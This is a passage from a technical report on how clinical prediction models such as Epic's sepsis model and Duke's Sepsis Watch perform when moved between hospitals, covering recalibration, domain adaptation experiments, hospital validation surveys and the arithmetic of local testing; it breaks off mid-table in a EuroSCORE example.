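The 60% sensitivity also excludes some sepsis patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would not have helped.

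### Live alerts and the definition of sepsis

Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 2 scored at least 0.82 at every site, so the gap was at least 0.17 where version 1 scored 0.65.

Some of version 2's advantage may come from doctors seeing its alerts. Under the definition used here, a patient has a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt them to do both. A patient whose organs are failing for some other reason then counts as a sepsis case, and the alert counts as correct. If this happened in ten of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the PPV would appear to be about 18% instead of 13%. An alert could also lower the apparent PPV if it leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ dysfunction, because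 it would then count as a false alarm.

The researchers point out that sepsis was no more common after the switch than before. This is only partly reassuring, because all four sites had already been using version 1's alerts. If those alerts had also influenced doctors' orders, the rate could have stayed the same.

Better evidence comes from a silent test, in which doctors do not see the model's scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, within the range of the four live sites, so a locally trained version 2 can perform this well without influencing the outcome.

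Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At the four live sites, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. In the silent test, counting only scores from before an antibiotic or culture order made no difference for Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before a lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. The average PPV across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in that analysis, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared.

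Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against two other official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition used in hospital quality reports and 0.85 for the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Changing the definition changed the AUROC by 0.09 with the same model and patients, nearly as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

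Every hospital in the two 2026 studies had trained or fine-tuned the model on its own patients, so neither study shows how well version 2 would work as Epic supplies it. Neither study assessed whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes, such as survival.

### Tertiary centres and emergency departments

Version 2 performed worst at the two tertiary centres. Wong, Currey and colleagues think sepsis that begins in the community is easier to recognise than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, when the patient is already ill with something else. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Encounters there typically lasted about five hours, so the patients probably included many at very low risk, whom a model can easily rank below those with sepsis.

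The silent test shows how much such differences can matter. Among patients whom triage nurses classed as needing immediate care, 18% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. Among those classed as "less urgent", 0.1% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.95. The model, the training data and the definition of sepsis were the same for both groups. The gap of 0.21 in AUROC is twice the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth, although the less urgent group's AUROC is based on only 30 sepsis cases.

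Comparing patients by whether they were admitted shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. The AUROC was 0.92 for patients who left the emergency department without being admitted and 0.75 for those admitted from it. Doctors admit patients partly because they suspect sepsis, so dividing patients by admission selects on something closely related to sepsis itself. Dividing them by triage mostly avoids this problem because triage happens on arrival.

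Hospital type mattered much less. The AUROC was 0.88 at Mass General Brigham's academic hospitals and 0.90 at its community hospitals. Long stays and complicated patients may therefore explain the weak results at Michigan and OHSU better than their status as academic centres does.

This makes patient mix a good explanation for much of the variation between the four health systems. Fine-tuning strengthens this explanation because it should remove some of the local differences in P(Y|X) that the recorded features can express. A correct model should also be well calibrated at each site, but the scores are a poor basis for checking that. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as risks, the average error for Sepsis-3 was about 5 percentage points, while only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. The evidence for the covariate-shift explanation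 of version 2 therefore comes from how well the model ranks patients.

### Epic's tools taken together

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the range Epic had reported. Chance explained less than 1% of the variation between sites.

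The sepsis figure comes from fewer places than the totals suggest. Nine of its eleven entries are hospitals studied by Lyons and colleagues. The other two are the 2021 validation and Kamran and colleagues' study, which both took place at Michigan in overlapping periods, so some hospitalisations probably count twice. Individual results range from 0.54 to 0.72, so a pooled average is of little use to a hospital.

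An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital. All three sepsis studies did test version 1, but their findings still matter for the organisations that were still using that version in 2025. The spokesperson also cited the validation at four health systems, but that study supports only the use of a fine-tuned version 2.

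Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Hospitals can identify a transfer or a death much more easily than the onset of sepsis. This fits the view that the definition of the outcome caused much of the trouble with version 1 of the sepsis model, though the two models also use different features.

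Epic's end-of-life index predicts death, an outcome whose definition is unlikely to be disputed, yet its AUROC fell from 0.89 at Epic's sites to 0.76 pooled across three studies. Patient mix is a plausible reason, because groups chosen for one serious illness tend to have more similar risks. Two of the studies included only cancer patients and reported AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered people aged 65 and over and reported 0.82.

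The index's error rates at a fixed threshold also differed between the two groups. A score of 45 or more flagged 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died and 30% of those who survived. Among the people aged 65 and over, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived. As with the thresholds for version 2, a correct model could show the same pattern.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

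Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used since 2018, had a better result at new hospitals. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on the stored records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They report no retraining on Summa's patients.

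The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four departments. At Duke, it had been 0.882 in the original test and 0.943 on later patients. The model therefore ranked patients about as well in Ohio as at Duke, even though the Ohio patients came from the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The theory would predict this if the two places differed mainly in their patients and the model was close to correct. Valan and colleagues used a sepsis definition that Duke had developed earlier, which avoids one of the main problems with version 1 of Epic's model. But they did not compare Sepsis Watch with a model trained at Summa, and the AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks were right.

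The test conditions also favoured the model. All the patients came through an emergency department, and only the first 36 hours counted, so the test left out most of the sepsis that develops during a long stay. The definition required a blood culture order, signs of organ damage and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. The model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, which could show many patients approaching the definition. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, the definition based on inflammation and organ dysfunction was likewise the easiest to predict, with an AUROC 0.05 higher than for Sepsis-3.

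Most alerts were still false. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV was between 16% and 24%, close to the 13% to 26% for version 2 of Epic's model. However, Valan and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting an alert as correct only if the patient met the sepsis definition within 12 hours. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same patients, with the same definition and rule for counting alerts, but they did not have access to Epic's model.

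## Experiments on adapting a model to a new hospital

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did well at hospitals that had fitted it to their own patients. Local fitting is one of several ways to adapt a model, which differ in the kind of shift they can correct and the data they need.

| Remedy | Data needed from the target | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Features only | A model of the wrong form, under covariate shift |
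| Intercept recalibration | Predictions and the outcome rate | An error that multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, as in label shift |
| Intercept-and-slope recalibration | Predictions and outcomes for the same patients | The same error, and predictions that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Fine-tuning the last layers of a network | Features and outcomes | A change in how the network's internal features relate to the outcome |
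| Full retraining from the source model | Features and outcomes, usually for more patients | Any change in P(Y\|X) that the recorded features can express |
| Pooled training | Features and outcomes | Too few patients of some kind at either hospital |
| Feature alignment | Features, and in some versions outcomes | Differences in how hospitals record similar patients |

Weighting, pooled training and alignment also need the source hospital's patient records. The other methods need only its model.

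### Moving every prediction by one constant

Intercept recalibration adds a constant a to every patient's log odds:

new log odds = a + old log odds

The hospital chooses a so that the average new prediction equals its own outcome rate. *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* applies this to an older formula for pneumonia caught in hospital. Among Dutch trauma patients from 2017, the formula predicted an average risk of 6.4%, but 10.6% developed pneumonia. The constant is approximately

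a = log(0.106/0.894) − log(0.064/0.936) = −2.13 + 2.68 = 0.55

which multiplies every patient's odds by 1.73. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 8.4%, and one of 50% becomes 63%. When patients' risks vary, 0.55 is slightly too small to bring the average up to 10.6%, so in practice software searches for the exact value. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, which was 0.83.

Sometimes a hospital knows only the outcome rates in the two populations. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses the label-shift correction in this situation. In the model's development data, 45.6% of the men had a significant cancer, compared with 24.5% in the target population. The correction lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 28%. The researchers warn that the correction relies on assumptions about the two populations that may not hold.

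Without label shift, the correction can make predictions worse. In the original example, the outcome rate is 14.5% at hospital A and 26.5% at hospital B, but A's risks are already correct for B's patients. Correcting for the difference in outcome rates would raise the average prediction at B from 26.5% to 41%. Comparing B's outcome rate with the model's average prediction at B avoids this mistake because both are 26.5%, so a is zero.

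### Slopes and single coefficients

The Dutch trauma patients also show what a constant cannot repair. The formula's low predictions were too low and its high ones appeared too high, so raising a 50% prediction to 63% probably made it worse. Intercept-and-slope recalibration can correct this pattern:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

A logistic regression of the target's outcomes on the old log odds gives an intercept and a slope, b, called the calibration slope. For the trauma patients, b was about 0.6, so the real differences between patients, in log odds, were about 40% smaller than the formula implied. The first update left the slope unchanged.

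If a feature has a different meaning at the new hospital, neither kind of recalibration can help, and the next step is to change individual coefficients. *Effect of model updating strategies on the performance of prevalent diabetes risk* applies these steps to five models in a South African population of mixed ancestry. Adjusting the intercept alone multiplied the odds from the Cambridge model by 0.41. Every model also needed a smaller slope. After that, tests found no need to change individual coefficients in the Cambridge and Kuwaiti models, but the Omani model needed different weights for obesity, waist size and family history.

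Local knowledge can suggest which coefficients to change. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes a hospital that adapted a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The staff widened the definition of one feature, adjusted the coefficients and added a feature. When tested on separate patients, the adapted model ranked patients by risk about as well as a newly built model and was better calibrated.

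Updating a model does not always work. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, the updated models were still poorly calibrated, and none was of much use for deciding whom to treat. The researchers think the relationship between the features and death differed between populations. The death rate also changed from one dataset to the next. For one pneumonia model, it was 3.2% in the development data, 8.1% in the data used for the update and 9.6% in the test data.

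### Should a hospital recalibrate before it knows the cause?

Much of the guidance favours recalibrating whenever a model is miscalibrated at a new site. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, advise considering recalibration whenever there is evidence that it could make a model meaningfully more useful. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* calls it premature to discard a model that can be recalibrated. Its example is a breast cancer model that was tested in eight countries and whose calibration slope in a new country could plausibly lie between 0.41 and 1.58.

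*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to adjusting a model before asking why it is wrong. It gives the hypothetical example of a cancer recurrence model from hospital A that hospital B recalibrates because its pathologists work differently. If B is about to adopt A's methods, the original model will soon be better, even at B. If B's methods are unusual, most other hospitals should also prefer the original.

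They also discuss a real case in which the cause was informative. Models of prostate biopsy results gave different weights to a family history of the disease because research studies had asked every man about his relatives, while ordinary clinics tended to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore meant a higher risk in the clinics than in the studies.

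Changing only the intercept would be the wrong repair here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a research-based model predicts a risk of 30% for the 10% of men with a recorded family history and 20% for the rest, while the true risks at a clinic are 45% and 20%. The average prediction is 21%, but the outcome rate is 22.5%. Recalibrating the intercept raises the predictions to about 32% and 21.5% so that the averages match. The predictions are still 13 percentage points too low for men with a recorded family history, and they are now too high for the other men, for whom they had been correct. Someone who knew how clinics record family history would change only the family-history coefficient, and could make the same change at other clinics without collecting new data.

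In *ACCEPT 3.0*, Lim, Mehareen and colleagues (2026) tested the previous version of the ACCEPT model for COPD flare-ups on 5,181 patients in 18 countries. It predicted that 45% would have a moderate or severe flare-up within a year, but only 26% did. The researchers then adjusted the predictions using a separate constant for each country and the same slope for all countries, which raised the ratio of observed to predicted flare-ups from 0.57 to 0.99.

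They could not separate the possible causes, which include treatment, air quality, record-keeping and what patients and doctors count as a flare-up. The correction was still useful. If doctors treated every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, the gain over the old version would be equivalent to correctly treating about 3.5 more patients per 100, with no extra unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 5%, there was no visible gain for these flare-ups, because both versions put almost everyone's risk above the threshold.

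The test is lenient because the researchers recalibrated and evaluated the model on the same patients. Calibration was poor in some countries with few patients, such as Norway, which had 39. The AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, although a constant cannot change the ranking of patients within a country. The increase presumably comes from ranking patients across countries, because a British patient now gets a predicted flare-up rate about 3.2 times that of a South Korean patient with the same features.

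Swaminathan and colleagues differ from the usual guidance on what to do while the cause of miscalibration is unknown. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the cause, and the usual guidance does not forbid looking. Judging by the COPD model, waiting can do harm when predictions are far off and treatment depends on them. But a constant chosen without knowing the cause is reliable only while local conditions stay the same, and it is little guide to the next hospital. Checking definitions, units and recording habits first takes comparatively little effort and can reveal errors that no constant would fix.

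Recalibrating at every site is also difficult because many hospitals have too few patients. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. With 100 patients and an outcome rate of 15%, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.28, so the corrected odds could easily be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction. If the original model's error is smaller than that, it may be safer to leave the model unchanged. Lim and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating all the countries' constants together, which pulls those for small samples towards the average. They also give a formula for estimating the constant for a new place from its overall flare-up rate.

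### A case where weighting failed

Importance weighting needs no outcomes from the target hospital, so it suits a hospital that has just acquired a model. In the preprint *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) tried it on a model that predicts a patient's average blood pressure during an intensive-care stay from routine features such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. They trained the model on 7,167 stays from MIMIC-III, an older collection of records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU.

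The experiments measured accuracy by **R²**, which is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the test patients' average. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a negative R² means the model does worse than guessing that average. For systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, a version with 16 features that both databases recorded had an R² of 0.214 in Boston.

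To compute the weights, Azam and Singh trained a classifier to tell the two databases apart. They weighted each Boston patient by the estimated probability of coming from eICU divided by the probability of coming from Boston, and kept all weights between 0.1 and 10.

| Version tested on eICU | R² |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.170 |
| Weighted towards patients like eICU's | −0.141 |
| Recalibrated with a straight line | 0.024 |
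| Recalibrated with a flexible rising curve | 0.016 |

Weighting recovered little of the loss. Azam and Singh conclude that a simple covariate shift cannot explain the failure. This is probably right, but it does not follow from the weighting result alone. Weighting helps when the model has the wrong form, and only if the source has enough patients like the target's. It could have failed because few Boston patients resembled eICU's, because the limit on the weights was too tight, or because the weights added as much error through noise as they removed by reducing bias.

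The negative R² is better evidence. If P(Y|X) were the same in both databases and the model had learned it well, its predictions could not be less accurate than predicting the eICU average for every patient, except by chance. So the model was badly wrong for these patients, either because it had never learned the right relation between X and Y for them or because that relation had changed.

A constant error of 7 or 8 mmHg in the predictions could explain most of the gain from recalibration. Such an error could come from different measuring habits, different treatment or an unrecorded difference between the patients. It is large enough to make R² negative for a model that explains only a fifth of the variation at its original hospital. Even after recalibration, the model explained only about 2% of the variation in eICU, so a constant error was not the only problem.

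Some details of the study are hard to reconcile. Azam and Singh say they fitted the recalibration on Boston patients, whose data contain no information about eICU, so it is unclear why it helped so much. Elsewhere they give the unchanged 16-feature model an R² of −0.115 instead of −0.170, without explaining the difference. They also report that a 22-feature version had a better R² in eICU (−0.024) but a larger typical error (18.7 mmHg against 17.3), which is impossible if both versions were tested on the same patients. The study is some evidence that weighting can fail, but its exact numbers are not very reliable.

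### Five strategies for predicting sepsis

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared most of the remedies that need local outcomes. It used 216,536 ICU stays from three databases: eICU, MIMIC-IV and HiRID, the last from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. The neural networks predicted sepsis six hours ahead from a few fixed features and 48 measurements that change during a stay.

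They first tested how much the 48 measurements differed between databases. For each pair of databases, 18 to 29 measurements differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. With so many patients, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The two American databases differed significantly on the largest number of measurements, 29, but only seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount, compared with 16 and 18 for the two pairs that included HiRID. At least one difference may be due to reporting, since the percentage of immature white blood cells ran from 0 to 100 in one database and from 0 to 10 in the others.

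Tranchellini and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on one database and tested them on another. They did not test transfer between the two American databases because some hospitals might appear in both. The table shows the range of AUROC across the three networks.

| Source → target | Used unchanged | Trained on 5% of the target's data | Trained on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.65–0.68 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.72–0.77 |
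| eICU → HiRID | 0.65–0.69 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.72–0.77 |
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.63–0.67 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.74–0.76 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.60–0.61 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.70 |

Training on all of the target hospital's data raised the AUROC by an average of 0.09. This is about three times the typical gap that Rockenschaub and colleagues found when they trained on several sources at once.

The five strategies were to use the source model unchanged, adapt it with local data, train a model from scratch on local data, pool both databases, and align their features. There were two ways to adapt the model. What Tranchellini and colleagues call **fine-tuning** trains only the last layers of the source network on the new patients' data and keeps the earlier ones frozen. **Retraining** starts from the source network's weights and lets every layer change.

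**Feature alignment** trains one network on both databases and penalises it if its internal features reveal which database a patient came from:

total loss = loss at source + loss at target + λ × difference between the features

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version, CORAL, compares how the internal features vary together in the two databases. The other, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the features' averages after transforming the features so that the averages also reflect other differences in their distribution.

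The best strategy depended on the amount of local data. With up to 8,000 local stays, retraining ranked first and pooling second. Between 8,000 and 32,000, the two alignment methods ranked highest. Above 32,000, pooling had the best AUROC, while local training did best on a second measure that gives more weight to how many alerts are true. Fine-tuning consistently performed poorly.

### Checking the ranking

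Tranchellini and colleagues write that an unchanged source model consistently beat a local one when only 5% of the target's data was available. Their results contradict this for eICU, where the local network had the higher AUROC for all three designs. But 5% is about 1,200 stays in HiRID, 2,600 in MIMIC-IV and 5,000 in eICU, and the results are more consistent when compared by number of stays. With about 5,000 local stays, of which 230 to 300 involved sepsis, the local network had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Many of the differences are small, though, and HiRID's test data include only 170 stays with sepsis, so an AUROC there has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

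The ranking for the largest samples also covers different hospitals from the other two rankings. HiRID has only 24,000 training stays, so it is never the target in the group with more than 32,000. All the results in that group come from models moved from HiRID, the smallest source, to the American databases. Pooling and local training may have done well there both because local data were plentiful and because the source dataset was small.

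The advantage of alignment may come at least partly from the extra weight that the alignment runs gave the target's patients. In those runs, the researchers repeated the smaller database until it was as large as the other, so the target's patients counted for half of the training data. In ordinary pooling, 1,200 stays from HiRID would make up about 1% of a training set shared with eICU. A run with λ set to zero would have shown how much of the gain came from this weighting.

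Alignment may also fail elsewhere. If sepsis were three times as common at the target hospital, features informative about sepsis should be distributed differently there, and penalizing that difference would remove useful information. The experiment hardly tested this, because the sepsis rates in these databases were similar, between 4.6% and 6.3%. Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a hospital with about 1,000 cases could use alignment to get a model nearly as good as one built on years of data, although retraining did better than alignment at that size in their own ranking.

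*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found little benefit from a version of alignment that uses no outcomes from the target, though it studied changes over time in one population rather than a move between hospitals. The study added 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019 to older data with outcomes, and the resulting model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained in the ordinary way.

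The poor result for fine-tuning applies to the version with frozen layers. Retraining from a source model, which many researchers would also call "fine-tuning", did well. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports on a large network first trained on MIMIC-IV. Used unchanged on three other databases, it had an average AUROC of about 0.65. After fine-tuning on 30% of a target's data, it did better than networks trained from scratch on all of it, except in eICU.

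None of these rankings covers calibration. Tranchellini and colleagues also gave sepsis cases extra weight during training, which is a common way to handle rare outcomes but makes the predicted risks too high. To use the outputs as risks, a hospital would have to recalibrate them, whichever strategy it chose.

### What another hospital's data are worth

A hospital does not have to choose between the source model and its own data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* describes a compromise for linear models, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

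squared error on the target's patients + α × squared distance between β and the source model's coefficients

The source model has no effect when α is zero and stays almost unchanged when α is very large. When the model is a single rate, α acts like a number of extra patients with the source's outcome rate. In the frailty example, A's model predicts 15% for level-1 patients, but the true risk at B is 22%. If B has followed 30 such patients, seven of whom had the outcome, and α is 100, the estimate is (7 + 15)/130 = 17%. With 220 outcomes among 1,000 patients, it would be (220 + 15)/1,100 = 21%. The estimate moves closer to B's own rate as B follows more patients. A hospital can choose α by testing several values on its own patients.

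The researchers use a similar method for models made of decision trees. It keeps the rules each tree uses to sort patients and moves the predictions at the ends of the branches towards the local results. This needs data from fewer patients than relearning the rules.

They applied these methods to nine intensive-care databases and varied the number of local patients. With very few local patients, using the source model unchanged worked best. With more, adapting it worked best. Outside data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For five of the databases, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the outcome. This range is consistent with the crossover near 5,000 stays in the sepsis experiment.

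Outside data was far less useful where the patients were very different. For predicting two blood measurements at a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on the other databases, which contain mostly adults, was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. Adding more outside data would help only slowly. In earlier work by Burger and colleagues, quadrupling the outside data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data.

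## How hospitals check a model before and after they switch it on

A hospital can test a model on its own patients whether or not it adapts the model. Surveys measure how many American hospitals say they run such tests, but not how well they run them.

### Who tests and who does not

In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey on information technology. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, that is, whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

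The remaining hospitals include those that tested only some or a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates these from hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of check | 2023: all or most models | 2023: some or few | 2024: all or most models | 2024: some or few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
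| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after switch-on | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

Nong and colleagues' percentages probably include only hospitals that tested most of their models, because they are very close to those in the first column. In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, so only about 3% reported testing none.

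Hospitals tend to do either all three of these checks or none. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three on most or all of their models in 2024, while 33% reported none of the three for most of their models.

Testing was more common at hospitals that build their own models, have higher profit margins or belong to a hospital group, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and colleagues think this is because testing a model takes much the same expertise as building one. Hospitals that buy a model trained elsewhere are less likely to test it, although they have more reason to worry about transfer than hospitals that trained a model on their own patients. *Generative AI adoption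 is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in the 2025 survey used models from the supplier of their record software.

The surveys are limited because one person answers for each hospital, and only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. According to MedTech Dive, enthusiasm for AI and worry about bias may also have led hospitals to overstate their testing. The published results don't include what the tests consisted of or what they found. Nong told the podcast Tradeoffs (2025) about her earlier interviews with staff at 13 academic medical centres, where the review process ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool to a single person who decided.

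UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents a smaller and more recent study of methods, by KLAS Research and a centre at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh. The researchers interviewed 27 American health-care leaders in May and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Almost all those whose organisations used AI from outside suppliers said they evaluated it first, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for testing it, such as a copy of the hospital's live system.

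Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* shows that the 44% is 11 of 25 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The tools they mentioned most often were for writing clinical notes rather than predicting outcomes. UPMC (2026) also promotes its own testing platform in the announcement.

The leaders interviewed meant different things by "validation". Some meant checking that a tool fits into the staff's work, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and safety over time. Some found it hard to test AI that a supplier had built into its own software. If hospitals in the national survey varied as much in how they understood the question, the survey's percentages cover everything from a short pilot to a full study.

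### Why one good result is not enough

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One example is a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found, on average, 0.65 deaths for every death it predicted. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the ratio at a new hospital should fall, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The model could therefore predict more than four times the actual number of deaths at one hospital and only about half the actual number at another.

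Van Calster and colleagues question the rule at some journals that every new model needs one external test, because researchers may then report only a setting where the model did well. They still want external validation, but they want it done at many hospitals and followed by a local study before a hospital uses the model.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. Both papers recommend local testing, but they differ on whether results from other hospitals are still worth collecting.

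### A local check, step by step

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 2% of them, or 200, develop the condition that the model predicts.

The hospital first compares its definitions with those used to develop the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which 40 clinicians recorded whether patients used hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

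The hospital can then run the model on current patients without showing staff its predictions, as in the silent test of Epic's sepsis model. This tests the model on records as staff actually enter them, with their delays and gaps. It also prevents successful alerts from making a correct model look wrong. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk without treatment, and an alert leads to treatment that halves it. Only about 20 will have the outcome, so the model will appear to have predicted twice as many cases as occurred. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to predict 20%, these patients may no longer trigger an alert, and without the treatment their risk would return to 40%.

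Next comes the alert threshold. A threshold of 5% implies that the hospital would accept 19 false alarms for one true alert, because 19 of every 20 patients with a 5% risk do not have the condition. **Net benefit** uses this exchange rate to put true and false alerts on one scale. For a threshold t,

net benefit = true alerts / patients − (false alerts / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a predicted risk above 5%, and 120 of these develop the condition. The net benefit is

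120/10,000 − 880/10,000 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0074

The model's net benefit is equivalent to 74 true alerts and no false ones. This is better than raising an alert for every patient, which would give a net benefit of −0.032, or never raising one, which would give 0. The hospital also has to check whether its staff can respond to about three alerts a day.

To draw a calibration plot, the hospital sorts patients by predicted risk into, say, ten equal groups. It then plots each group's average prediction against the share of its patients who had the outcome. If the predictions are right, the points lie close to the diagonal. When the condition is this rare, the group with the highest predictions is the most informative. In the example, that group has 1,000 patients and 120 cases, so the observed risk is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%. A group of the same size with an average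 prediction of 0.2% should contain two cases, but finding none or four would not be surprising.

The hospital should repeat the calibration check for subgroups such as women, older patients and ethnic minorities. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have about 20 cases. The standard error of its ratio of observed to predicted cases would be about 22%, so the check could find only large errors.

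### How long a hospital has to wait

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which here means patients with the condition. At an incidence of 2%, that requires 5,000 to 10,000 admissions.

| Admissions per year | Cases per year | Wait for 100 cases | Wait for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | 3 months | 6 months |
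| 10,000 | 200 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2,300 | 46 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5 years | 10 years |

About 30% of the hospitals in Everson and colleagues' survey are critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote, and have no more than about 25 beds. If patients stayed four days on average, such a hospital could reach 2,300 admissions a year only if every bed were always full. Running the model on stored records would shorten the wait if those records resemble the data the software will read in use.

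Even 100 cases give only a rough estimate of a model's performance. The standard error is about 10% for the ratio of observed to predicted cases and about 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.75. In the earlier tests on stored records, transferred models often had an AUROC 0.02 or 0.03 below that of a local model, and a hospital could not detect a loss of that size with 100 cases. It would need about 800 cases to reduce the standard error of the AUROC to 0.01.

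Small hospitals also lack staff who can do this work. Nong told Tradeoffs that they have "two bad choices": to use tools they cannot validate, or to avoid AI and perhaps miss its benefits. She would like the government to support them through regional centres that provide technical help, as it did when hospitals adopted electronic records.

A hospital in this position has to rely largely on results from elsewhere, which is one reason to keep external validation. Another is that external results show how much a hospital can learn from a small local test. In the COVID-19 example, the prediction interval implies that a typical hospital's ratio of observed to predicted deaths differed from the average by a factor of about 1.7. With only 20 deaths, a hospital could estimate its own ratio to within a factor of about 1.25, which would be a better guide to its own patients than the average of all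 24 groups. But if hospitals typically differed from the average by only 10%, a hospital would need about 100 cases of its own before its estimate was more accurate than the average.

There is a strong case for testing a model locally, but local testing does not replace external validation, because only tests at many hospitals can show how much the model's performance varies between them.

### When the AUROC stays the same and the risks do not

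A model that passes its local check can still become inaccurate later. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. The study covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
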